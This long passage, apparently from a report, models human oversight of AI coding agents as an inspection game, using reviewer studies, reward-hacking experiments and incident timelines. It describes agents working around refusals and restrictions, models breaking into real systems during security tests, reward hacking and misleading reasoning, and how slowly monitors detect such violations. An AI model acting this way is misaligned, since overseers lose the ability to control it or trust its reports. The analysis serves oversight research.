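The slow start assumed that the team's check rate rises smoothly, but real reviewers may react sharply to a failure and then relax. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people completing six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly failed its tests for another, and contained a *silent defect*, an error that the supplied tests did not reveal, for the remaining one. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

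In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8 percent). After seeing how their solutions had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4 percent) in the second round. Feedback can apparently raise scrutiny a lot after just three tasks, though part of the gain may come from practice or from participants realizing what the experiment was about. Real teams seldom get a complete account of what they missed before their next task.

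The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and across all tasks participants fixed silent defects about equally often before and after the visible failure (39 and 40 percent), so the result needs replication. If it holds up, one uneventful task is enough to end the extra alertness. Such a reviewer forgets far faster than one who follows fictitious play, which gives every past result equal weight. A team of such reviewers would check closely after each incident and soon return to its earlier level, so its check rate might never reach the threshold that deters violations.

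Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they had missed a silent defect, so asking reviewers whether they are still careful will not reveal much. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. Those who knew the programming language better were better at finding defects, but those who had used AI agents more were not.

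That result matters if using agents wears down the skills that reviewers depend on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it does in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their position paper draws on research from other areas of automation and doesn't measure how fast code reviewers lose skill. If the effect is real, the share of violations that a check catches declines even when reviewers keep reading everything. Both equilibrium rates in the team's game are inversely proportional to that share, so the equilibrium moves as well, and reviewers could keep adapting without ever reaching it.

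### Why clean reviews teach so little about rare failures

Reviewers who lower their guard after good experiences may be learning correctly, but good experiences are weak evidence about rare failures. If each task contains a violation with probability p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least a 5 percent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

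which is the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate. For n = 17, the median number of reviews in the GitHub study, it is about 16 percent. So even if all 17 had been clean, the reviewer could not have excluded a violation in every sixth or seventh task. (The actual records were not clean, since reviewers approved only about a third of pull requests outright.) A single violation among the 17 would raise the limit to 25 percent.

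This assumes that a check never misses a violation. If a check catches a violation with probability q, a clean review has probability 1 − pq, and the upper limit has to be divided by q. The last column uses the paid testers' catch rate for q.

| Clean reviews in a row | Upper limit if checks catch everything | Upper limit if checks catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16% | no limit |
| 59 | 5% | 36% |
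| 299 | 1% | 7% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

If a reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of violations, 17 clean reviews can't rule out even a violation in every task. The reviewer would need about 22,000 clean reviews to bring the upper limit on the violation rate below 0.1 percent. A team that checks 50 tasks a day would take 60 days to reach 3,000 reviews and 440 days to reach 22,000.

The team needs more evidence when the stakes are higher. If the loss from an undetected violation is R times the loss from doing a check, a check that catches every violation stops being worthwhile once the violation rate falls below 1/R. A team that wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low before it stops checking needs about 3R clean reviews. That is 59 reviews for the software team, whose R is 20, and about 3,000 when R is 1,000.

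A reviewer could reasonably stop sooner than that. One who only wants to minimize average losses, and who initially considers every violation rate equally likely, would estimate the rate at 1/(n + 2) after n clean reviews. For R = 20, that estimate falls below the threshold after 19 clean reviews, so relaxing after a few weeks of good results can be sensible when mistakes do little harm. At R = 1,000, the reviewer would need 999 clean reviews, and few of the GitHub reviewers can have had close to that many. People who relax equally fast in both situations are habituating, or at least aren't adjusting to the stakes.

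The calculation also treats tasks as interchangeable, but a thousand harmless file listings are weak evidence of what the agent will do when an upload fails. Habituation weakens the evidence as it accumulates, because reviewers who look less closely find fewer violations, and their record then appears to justify looking even less closely. One remedy is to share results. The 400 reviewers in the GitHub study had more than 11,000 reviews between them, enough to bound the rate of quite rare failures if they had been reviewing the same system carefully and had pooled their results.

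### People playing the inspection game

Laboratory experiments can show how close human overseers come to equilibrium when they know the payoffs. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) had people play employers, who chose whether to inspect, and employees, who chose whether to work or shirk.

| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
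|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | employer 30, employee 20 | employer 10, employee 15 |
| Employer doesn't inspect | employer 45, employee 20 | employer 5, employee 35 |

In the single-round equilibrium, employers inspect 75 percent of the time and employees shirk 75 percent of the time. When players faced the game repeatedly in the experiment, employers inspected 70 percent of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only about 46 percent of the time. If the two choices were independent, shirking went uninspected in about 14 percent of rounds, so the equilibrium forecast of 19 percent would have been too pessimistic.

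The payoffs help explain why employees stayed so far from the prediction. When employers inspect 70 percent of the time, shirking earns an employee an average of 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 35 = 21 points, and working earns 20. An employee who works too often loses an average of only one point each time and so has little incentive to change, as with Roth and Erev's responders in the ultimatum game.

Employers had more to gain by changing. With employees shirking 46 percent of the time, an inspection reduced the employer's payoff in that round by 5.8 points on average. Inspecting so often makes sense only if it discourages shirking in later rounds. Nosenzo and colleagues point out that a game that may always continue for another round can have other equilibria. In one, the employer never inspects and the employee shirks only once every several rounds. Behavior far from the one-round equilibrium may therefore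 be close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, so an assessor should ask which equilibrium a safety claim refers to.

In other versions of the experiment, the results were further from the prediction. Some employers could spend points after an inspection to punish or reward the employee. In theory this changes nothing, because a selfish employer would never spend the points. But shirking fell to 29 percent with either option, and to 15 percent when employers could give rewards without inspecting first.

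These rates are averages over many rounds, so they can't show whether players were still adjusting at the end. The employers also had better information than most overseers of AI systems, because the employers' payoffs revealed whether the employee had shirked, even in rounds without an inspection.

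## Estimating how fast the AI side changes

Reviewers change over dozens of prompts or months of reviews. An AI system can change in three ways, each at its own speed. Within a task, an agent can respond to a refusal by trying something else, even though its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. During training, reinforcement learning can strengthen any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that the checks fail to penalize. When the developer replaces one model with another, behavior can change overnight.

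The replicator equations for the software team's game assume that both sides shift their behavior gradually in response to past payoffs. That assumption fits training much better than it fits the other two.

| When the change happens | What changes | Natural unit | Does a game with gradual learning on both sides describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a task | The agent's next attempt | Minutes or hours | No, because it all happens inside one round |
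| During training | The weights, in small steps | Training steps | Yes, if the reward depends on the checks that the overseer is adjusting |
| Between releases | The whole model | Weeks or months | No, because each release sets a new starting point |

### Within one task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and was using internally under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and in some cases it worked around the limits on what it could do without approval. It once spent about an hour getting past a restriction that had stopped earlier models.

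The catch rate for a single attempt overstates how well a check stops an agent that keeps trying. If a check stops each attempt with probability q and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts gets through with probability 1 − qⁿ. With q = 0.9, an agent that gives up after one refusal gets through 10 percent of the time, and an agent that tries up to ten times gets through 65 percent of the time. Neither agent has learned anything in the game's sense, since its next task starts from the same weights. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true probability could be higher or lower. A reviewer may become suspicious after two refusals, but the agent may also use each refusal to find out what the check looks for.

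An agent that keeps working after a refusal isn't always committing a violation. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but carried on with the work, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for alternatives by design, and that users often want this, for example when an agent finds a way to finish without touching sensitive data. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Unless the logs record which of these the user meant, an assessor can't tell which later actions the user would have stopped, and so can't count violations.

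An instruction can also become less effective within a task. Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic replayed parts of the most serious session, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came right before its next step. With one turn in between, it stopped in 55 percent, with two in 45 percent and with three in 40 percent. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model had taken harmful actions earlier in the session, which may have made it more likely to continue, so a reminder might stay effective for longer in an ordinary session.

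Anthropic also paused the session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of its answers. That share dropped to about 15 percent by the 250th action and later to nearly zero. It jumped back to about 40 percent after the software condensed the session's history a second time to save space, though the first condensation had no such effect. An assessor who tests an agent only at the start of a session would miss changes like these.

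### During training

Most of the evidence about training concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored to earn the reward without doing the task. Here the scoring program corresponds to the overseer, and a successful hack corresponds to an undetected violation.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small language models on programming problems in 325 runs, using 33 combinations of model, problem order and other settings. In some runs the model could hack the problems by writing its own lenient tests, and in others by writing code that handled only the examples it had seen. They define *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled outputs are hacks.

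The agent's replicator equation shows why a rare behavior can take over quickly. It is equivalent to

d/dt ln(v/(1 − v)) = η(1 − 5c),

so with a constant check rate, the log-odds of a violation change by the same amount at every step. Suppose η is 0.05 per training step, nothing is checked, and the model starts by hacking in one output per thousand. The hacking rate reaches 1 percent at step 46, 10 percent at step 94, 50 percent at step 138 and 90 percent at step 182. Nothing sudden happens to the model, but a graph of the hacking rate looks flat at first and then shoots up. If the behavior had been ten times rarer at the start, onset would have come only 46 steps later. Checks slow the process down. A check rate of 10 percent doubles the time to onset, and at 20 percent the behavior doesn't spread at all.

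Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more at the start often doesn't reach onset sooner, although this formula predicts that it should. Repeated runs with identical settings also reached onset at different times. Even using the median onset time of five runs to predict the median of five more would have given an average error of 24 percent.

One reason is that the advantage of hacking varies from problem to problem. A correct solution earns the same reward as a hack, so hacking gains nothing on problems the model can already solve. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be why the onset of hacking came relatively early when training began with the easy problems. That order grouped the hard problems near the end, where there were few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

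The training method also magnifies rare successes. It scores each output relative to the other outputs for the same problem. If one hack succeeds and every other output fails, the hack's score is almost 4 standard deviations above the average in a group of 16 outputs, and almost 8 in a group of 64. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare hack. In the experiments, which used 16 to 64 outputs per problem, onset tended to come earlier with larger groups.

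Deng and colleagues also built a simulator and fitted it to ten completed runs of the smaller model. It predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11 percent. They used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset in real training by 97 percent on average compared with four standard orders. A developer could use such forecasts to decide when to look more closely. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that already recognizes the hack, so it can't forecast a kind of violation that nobody has thought of.

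Other experiments differ widely in speed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After preliminary training on examples that included some hacks, the models still started with a hacking rate near zero, but all of them learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. The rate peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training in two of them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models of the Qwen family learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Yet the models that Deng and colleagues trained belong to the same family, so slow learning in one training environment is weak evidence that learning will be slow in another.

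Unwanted behavior can also spread beyond the hack that training rewarded. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in the company's training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with four open models. When the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most settings. In one run, the model learned to hack and later stopped.

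The wider misalignment was much less consistent. On a test of whether a model will frame a colleague, two runs of the same model with the same settings ended at 65 and 39 percent. Rates stayed low on most of the other tests. For most runs, the researchers tested a single checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from right after hacking peaked, so it's unclear from those runs whether the misalignment arose before, during or after the rise in hacking. Only one run has results for every checkpoint.

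### When developers notice

In the example with η = 0.05, 3 percent of outputs are hacks at step 69, which is another 69 steps before onset. A random sample of 100 outputs at that point has a 95 percent chance of including at least one hack, compared with 10 percent at step 0. Hacking can therefore be noticed early even when the curve looks abrupt, if someone reads outputs during the run and can recognize the behavior.

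Developers have not always checked for unsafe behavior during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training, and that the assessment revealed several problems. Golechha and colleagues found another obstacle to detection. When they penalized a model for moving too far from its original behavior, it still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. A reviewer who relied on that reasoning would have noticed the hacking later or not at all.

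Outside training, the delay can be far longer. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August at the earliest. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant ones, and a later search covered about 481 million. The runs involved each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an overseer who reacted within an hour could have stopped most of the activity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now has tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The 30 minutes do not include the time before detection, which was seven months in Anthropic's case.

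### A deployed system that keeps learning

A model usually learns from a scoring program that is separate from the people who later review its work. In that case, even if training follows the game's equations, the model's behavior settles in response to the scoring program rather than the reviewers. Doubling the rate at which reviewers check the model's work doesn't change the rewards it received in training months earlier.

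*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' responses and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. Because the model learns from these responses while users are still learning what to accept, this is the closest real case to gradual learning on both sides.

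The model twice learned behavior that its rewards failed to penalize. At first, the company discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the company noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward. In the Oversight Game, the overseer wanted the AI to ask before a risky step. Here, asking became a way to avoid writing code that might be penalized, so a falling violation rate alone doesn't show that the AI side has learned the right thing.

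If each release counted as one training step, the 100 steps in *Countdown-Code* would take about three weeks. Cursor reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for an earlier code-completion model, which would shorten the time to about a week. The conversion is rough, because Cursor's updates use billions of tokens of user interactions and may each change the model more or less than a step in a laboratory run. Even so, the AI side can change faster than a team's policy. At the slower pace, an overseer who reconsiders the check rate once a week would face about 34 new versions between reviews.

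Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in this arrangement because real users complain when the model doesn't do what they need. This is plausible for failures that users can see, but complaints give much less protection against violations that users don't notice, such as a defect in code that passes its tests.

### Between releases

Most deployed models do not learn from their overseers between releases. When OpenAI used a new model for long-running tasks internally, failures appeared that its existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also trained the model to keep track of instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of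 the safeguards in the several weeks since.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only low-severity cases. The test favored the safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them after studying such incidents. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier actions in a replay. OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions or incidents there were before or after the pause, so outsiders can't calculate a violation rate for either period.

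Both sides changed abruptly in this case. The model's tendency to persist came with the new weights, and the company responded by cutting off access and later restoring it under different rules. A learning equation can still describe the overseer between two releases. Suppose the current model violates in 2 percent of tasks and doesn't learn. In the software team's game, checking is worthwhile only when the violation rate is above 5 percent, so the check rate falls. With η = 0.01, it drops from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent over 500 tasks. If the next model violates in 20 percent of tasks, the team needs another 100 tasks to get back to a check rate of 20 percent. Each release therefore restarts the adjustment, and the team begins with a check rate suited to the previous model.

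Releases can also make behavior safer. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30 percent of the time. The old rate would have predicted the new models' behavior poorly, so an assessor has to measure each release separately. Biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, has also generally become less common across Anthropic's releases. Anthropic suspects, with some evidence, that changes to its training environments explain this decline.

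### Exploitation or plain error?

The team's game assumes that the agent responds to the check rate, but a deployed model with fixed weights usually has no information about that rate. Early harm may come from errors, such as misreading an instruction, which more checking would catch but not deter.

Some experiments support this. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested whether AI agents in a market collude less when told that somebody is monitoring their behavior or reasoning. The warning generally reduced collusion only a little. In one case, where the prompt had implicitly encouraged collusion, the agent colluded significantly more after being told that its reasoning would be monitored.

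Other evidence suggests that models do respond to how they are checked. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), five language models reported which factors lay behind a decision, over several rounds with feedback on their scores. They left out more of the factors that mattered when the amount of auditing depended on what they reported. The effect was clearer in the two strongest models when the interaction lasted longer. The paper treats this as evidence only of the direction of the response, not of any equilibrium.

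A fixed model may also exploit weak checks because of what it learned earlier. It could then overstep at a constant rate throughout deployment, as could a model that makes honest mistakes. A flat violation rate is therefore not enough to tell the two apart.

Training records help more. In runs where a model could see example tests, Deng and colleagues found two kinds of bad code that passed them and earned the reward. Many outputs were ordinary wrong solutions, and far fewer hardcoded the expected answers. Hardcoding nevertheless came to dominate, presumably because it passes reliably while a wrong solution passes by luck. When a behavior becomes more common under reward, that is a sign that the model is exploiting the reward. By the same reasoning, Anthropic took it as reassuring that the biased reasoning it saw in the Mythos 5 incident had not become more common during training runs. However,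 Fortune reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their models' misbehavior.

The labels in such records may be inaccurate. One of Deng and colleagues' rules counts an output as a hack if the model's own test rejects a known correct solution, but a model could write such a test by mistake. Some of the "hacking" measured before training may therefore have been error, which could partly explain why the measurement predicted onset so poorly.

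A more direct approach is to change what the model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use the style, so rates of 70 and 30 percent give a gap of 40 points. Plain errors should produce no gap, because they don't depend on what anyone rewards.

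Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow over training, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These results are good evidence that training can make a model responsive to its overseer, but they don't show how strongly a finished product, after safety training, responds to a software team that reads some of its commands.

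Researchers can edit a recorded session and replay it to test whether an agent overstepped because of a mistaken belief or because it disregarded the facts. If it misunderstood its situation, correcting the misunderstanding should stop it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, by contrast, went ahead in about 45 percent of replays from one decision point whether or not researchers added signs that its target was real, even though those signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target was real from about 11 to 88 percent. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route. A factual error therefore doesn't fully explain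 its behavior, though these results don't show that it was responding to weak checks.

For a deployed system, the clearest evidence would come from varying how heavily its work is checked. A team could randomly assign tasks to light or heavy checking, then thoroughly examine every task in both groups and count both attempted and successful violations. The agent must have a chance to respond to the level of checking, so a fixed model would have to be told which level applies, and a model that keeps learning would need several updates under each level. The team would need about 1,140 tasks per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 2 and 4 percent. At 50 thorough examinations a day, examining both groups would take about 46 days.

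Suppose the agent attempts violations in 5 percent of lightly checked tasks and 3 percent of heavily checked ones. The 2-percentage-point difference is the part that responds to checking, and the equilibrium model makes predictions only about that part. The remaining 3 percent may be plain error, but it could also include cases where the agent exploits weaknesses that heavier checking leaves in place.

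## Adding up the harm over a deployment

The software team's slow start produced about 90 undetected violations in 206 tasks, compared with about 8 in the same number of tasks at equilibrium. The slow start accounts for most of the harm if the deployment ends after a few hundred tasks, but very little of it if the deployment runs for a million.

### One slow start in a longer deployment

Assume for now that play reaches equilibrium at task 206 and stays there, with 0.04 undetected violations per task. After N tasks, the total is

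90 + 0.04 × (N − 206).

| Tasks | Undetected violations | At equilibrium throughout | Share from the slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 | 90 | 8 | 100% |
| 500 | 102 | 20 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 122 | 40 | 74% |
| 2,460 | 180 | 98 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 482 | 400 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 4,082 | 4,000 | 2% |

An assessor who knows only the equilibrium rate would forecast 40 undetected violations over 1,000 tasks, a third of the actual number. The slow start accounts for more than half of the total until about task 2,460. The average number of undetected violations per task takes about 20,500 tasks to come within 10 percent of its equilibrium value.

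These totals depend heavily on the assumption that the agent violates in half of all tasks while checks are too rare to deter it. The number of violations in the slow start is proportional to that share. At 10 percent, the slow start would produce 18 undetected violations, 10 of them excess. Below about 4.6 percent, there would be no excess. The most useful single measurement of a new agent's early behavior is therefore probably how often it violates when almost nobody checks.

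### Restarts

If only one model is deployed, its early violations have less effect on the average as the number of tasks grows. But if a new model arrives every 1,000 tasks and the process starts again, each 1,000 tasks bring another 122 undetected violations. The average then stays at 0.122 per task, about three times the equilibrium rate.

This result holds even if play doesn't move straight to equilibrium at task 206. In the best case, the agent commits no violations from then until the next model arrives, but 90 violations in 1,000 tasks still average 0.09 per task, more than twice the equilibrium rate.

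A restart may also be partial. If the team starts each new model at a check rate of 10 percent instead of 2, the average falls from 0.122 to 0.093, and starting at 15 percent lowers it to 0.070. The new model may also be better behaved than the last, as Anthropic's newer models were in the simulated incident.

A team whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day would get through the 206-task slow start in about five hours. Over a 60-day release, the slow start's 82 extra violations would add only about 3% to the 2,400 expected at equilibrium. But a team is unlikely to notice a problem, agree on a response and change its checking habits in five hours. If that takes days or weeks, a busy team's agents will complete far more than 206 tasks before the check rate is high enough.

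What matters is therefore the time constant τ of the team's check rate compared with the interval I between restarts, both in days. The slow start lasts about 1.03τ, and its excess works out at 0.41 violations per task for a period of length τ. Spread over the whole interval, the average number of undetected violations per task is

0.04 + 0.41 × τ/I,

as long as the interval is long enough for the check rate to pass 20 percent. The number of tasks per day drops out. Harm is double its equilibrium level when the time constant is about a tenth of the interval, which for a 60-day interval means six days.

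### How often new models arrive

Developers now replace their models about every two months. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 2026 (Riley, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, 2026), 60 days after Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), 69 days after Fable 5.1. The dates for the GPT-6 models come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and OpenAI's list of releases. The last column applies the formula to a team with a time constant of one week.

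| Old and new model | Release dates in 2026 | Days between them | Undetected violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 22, September 29 | 7 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | September 29, November 17 | 49 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | July 24, September 22 | 60 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | September 1, November 9 | 69 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | September 3, November 17 | 75 | 0.08 |

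At intervals of 49 to 75 days, undetected violations average about twice the equilibrium rate of 0.04. In the one-week interval, the check rate never reaches 20 percent, so the agent violates in half of all tasks throughout. I calculated that row directly because the formula doesn't cover it. The one-week time constant is a guess, since none of the studies of reviewers gives one for rising scrutiny. With a time constant of one day, the average rate for a 60-day interval would be only 0.047.

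A team that always switches to the most capable model restarts at a similar pace. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The lead on that index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The intervals vary a lot. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, the first four came 96, 104 and 16 days apart. The median covers all developers, so a team that stays with one developer would switch on a different schedule.

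Teams don't have to switch to every new model. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, so a team could keep it for a year. With a one-week time constant and one restart a year, the average would be 0.048. But reviewer turnover also causes restarts. A group of ten reviewers who each stay for two years gets a new member about every ten weeks, although only a tenth of the reviewing restarts each time.

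Some developers have recently slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adding six weeks of calibration to the development of each new model until January and will then decide whether to continue. Six more weeks between releases would stretch a 60-day interval to 102 days and cut the excess per task by about 40 percent. But if a company develops several models in parallel and delays each by six weeks, only the first gap between releases gets longer.

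### Delay in discovery

So far, we have assumed that the team starts raising its check rate at the first task. In practice, overseers can't correct what they haven't seen. If the team checks 2 percent of tasks and the agent commits a violation in half of them, then on average the team catches its first violation at the 100th task, after missing 49 others.

More generally, if the team checks a share c of tasks and a check catches a violation with probability q, the average number of undetected violations before the first catch is

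(1 − cq)/(cq).

The violation rate doesn't appear in this formula, so a lower rate spreads the same number of violations over more tasks. With c = 0.02 and the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, about 367 violations go undetected before the first catch.

Each day of delay adds harm at the full early rate. If the check rate stays at 2 percent for D days before it begins to rise, the average becomes

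0.04 + (0.41 × τ + 0.45 × D)/I.

For a 60-day release and a one-week time constant, a one-week delay raises the average from 0.09 to 0.14, and a 30-day delay raises it to 0.31. With a 54-day delay, the next model arrives before the check rate reaches 20 percent.

OpenAI took 54 days to learn that one of its agents had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, the agent gained access on June 18, 2026, OpenAI discovered it on August 11, and the company notified the government agency responsible on September 10. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister confirmed the September date and that the government is investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

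Two other cases from 2026 have dates from the developers themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to July 11–13 and the company's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible to July 20. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company disclosed three breaches by its models, the earliest of which dated to April. It identified all three on July 24. (The breach from January that Anthropic found even later was not among them.)

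| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August 11 | 54 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7 to 9 days |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | April at the earliest | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

All of these incidents occurred in tests of the models' capabilities, so they don't show how often violations happen in ordinary deployments. The Hugging Face and Anthropic tests also ran without safeguards that the companies use in released products, and Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The delays still matter for deployments, because safeguards can miss violations, which somebody then has to find in the records.

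The delay for Hugging Face depends on which event we count from. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team noticed agents with disallowed internet access around May 26, 55 days before July 20. Monitoring tools raised further alerts on June 27 and July 5. Staff responded to both, and after the second they took the affected server offline and closed the known weaknesses, but the tests resumed on July 7. An assessor should therefore count the delay until someone understands the problem well enough to stop it, which can be much longer than the delay until the first alert.

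Affected organizations can't be relied on to catch what AI developers miss. OpenAI acknowledged in its July 21 disclosure that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI made the connection. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that on July 16, after Hugging Face had announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. But the Australian government had noticed nothing, and neither had the two organizations Anthropic was able to reach.

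People can also discover a model's unsafe behavior too late to improve their oversight of that model. Anthropic identified one of its breaches, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, on the day it released Opus 5. A team that switched to each new Opus model would have learned about the old model's behavior just as the team was starting to adjust to the new one.

Known incidents probably understate the typical delay before a violation is discovered. A violation from July that takes eight months to surface won't appear in any list before March. One disclosure can also lead to other discoveries. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so without that disclosure the delay in Anthropic's case would presumably have been longer. The delay also makes a deployment's early incident count too low. If violations take 54 days to surface, a team at the end of a 60-day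 release knows only about those from the first six days.

### Irreversible harm

Adding up violations makes sense when each one does a moderate amount of damage that someone can repair. It works badly when a few of them are disasters, such as deleting the only copy of a database. If one undetected violation in 1,000 is irreversible and violations are independent of each other, the chance of at least one disaster among n undetected violations is

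1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is about 8.6 percent for the 90 violations during the slow start, and about 0.8 percent for the 8 violations that equilibrium would have produced over the same 206 tasks. Over 6,000 tasks with a restart every 1,000, the chance is about 52 percent, compared with 21 percent at equilibrium.

Nobody knows what share of violations are irreversible, and a team can't learn much about it from a slow start without a disaster. After 90 undetected violations and no disaster, the 95 percent upper limit on the share is about 3.3 percent, by the same calculation as for clean reviews. If the share were that high, the next 90 violations would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one disaster.

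The risk also depends on whether violations are independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that the agent has a flaw that makes one in ten of its violations irreversible, and otherwise none are, then one violation in 1,000 is still irreversible on average. But the chance of a disaster is now about 1.0 percent for 90 violations and 0.6 percent for 8. Most of the risk comes from having a flawed agent at all, and the slow start adds much less. But if many teams adopt the same flawed model in the same week, they could all suffer the disaster before any of them can warn the others.

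If violations are independent, the risk of disaster over a full cycle of the replicator model depends only on their total number, so the stretch with few violations also makes up for the extra risk at other times. But a team that suffers a disaster at task 100 loses the database for the rest of the cycle, and may shut the agent down before violations become less frequent.

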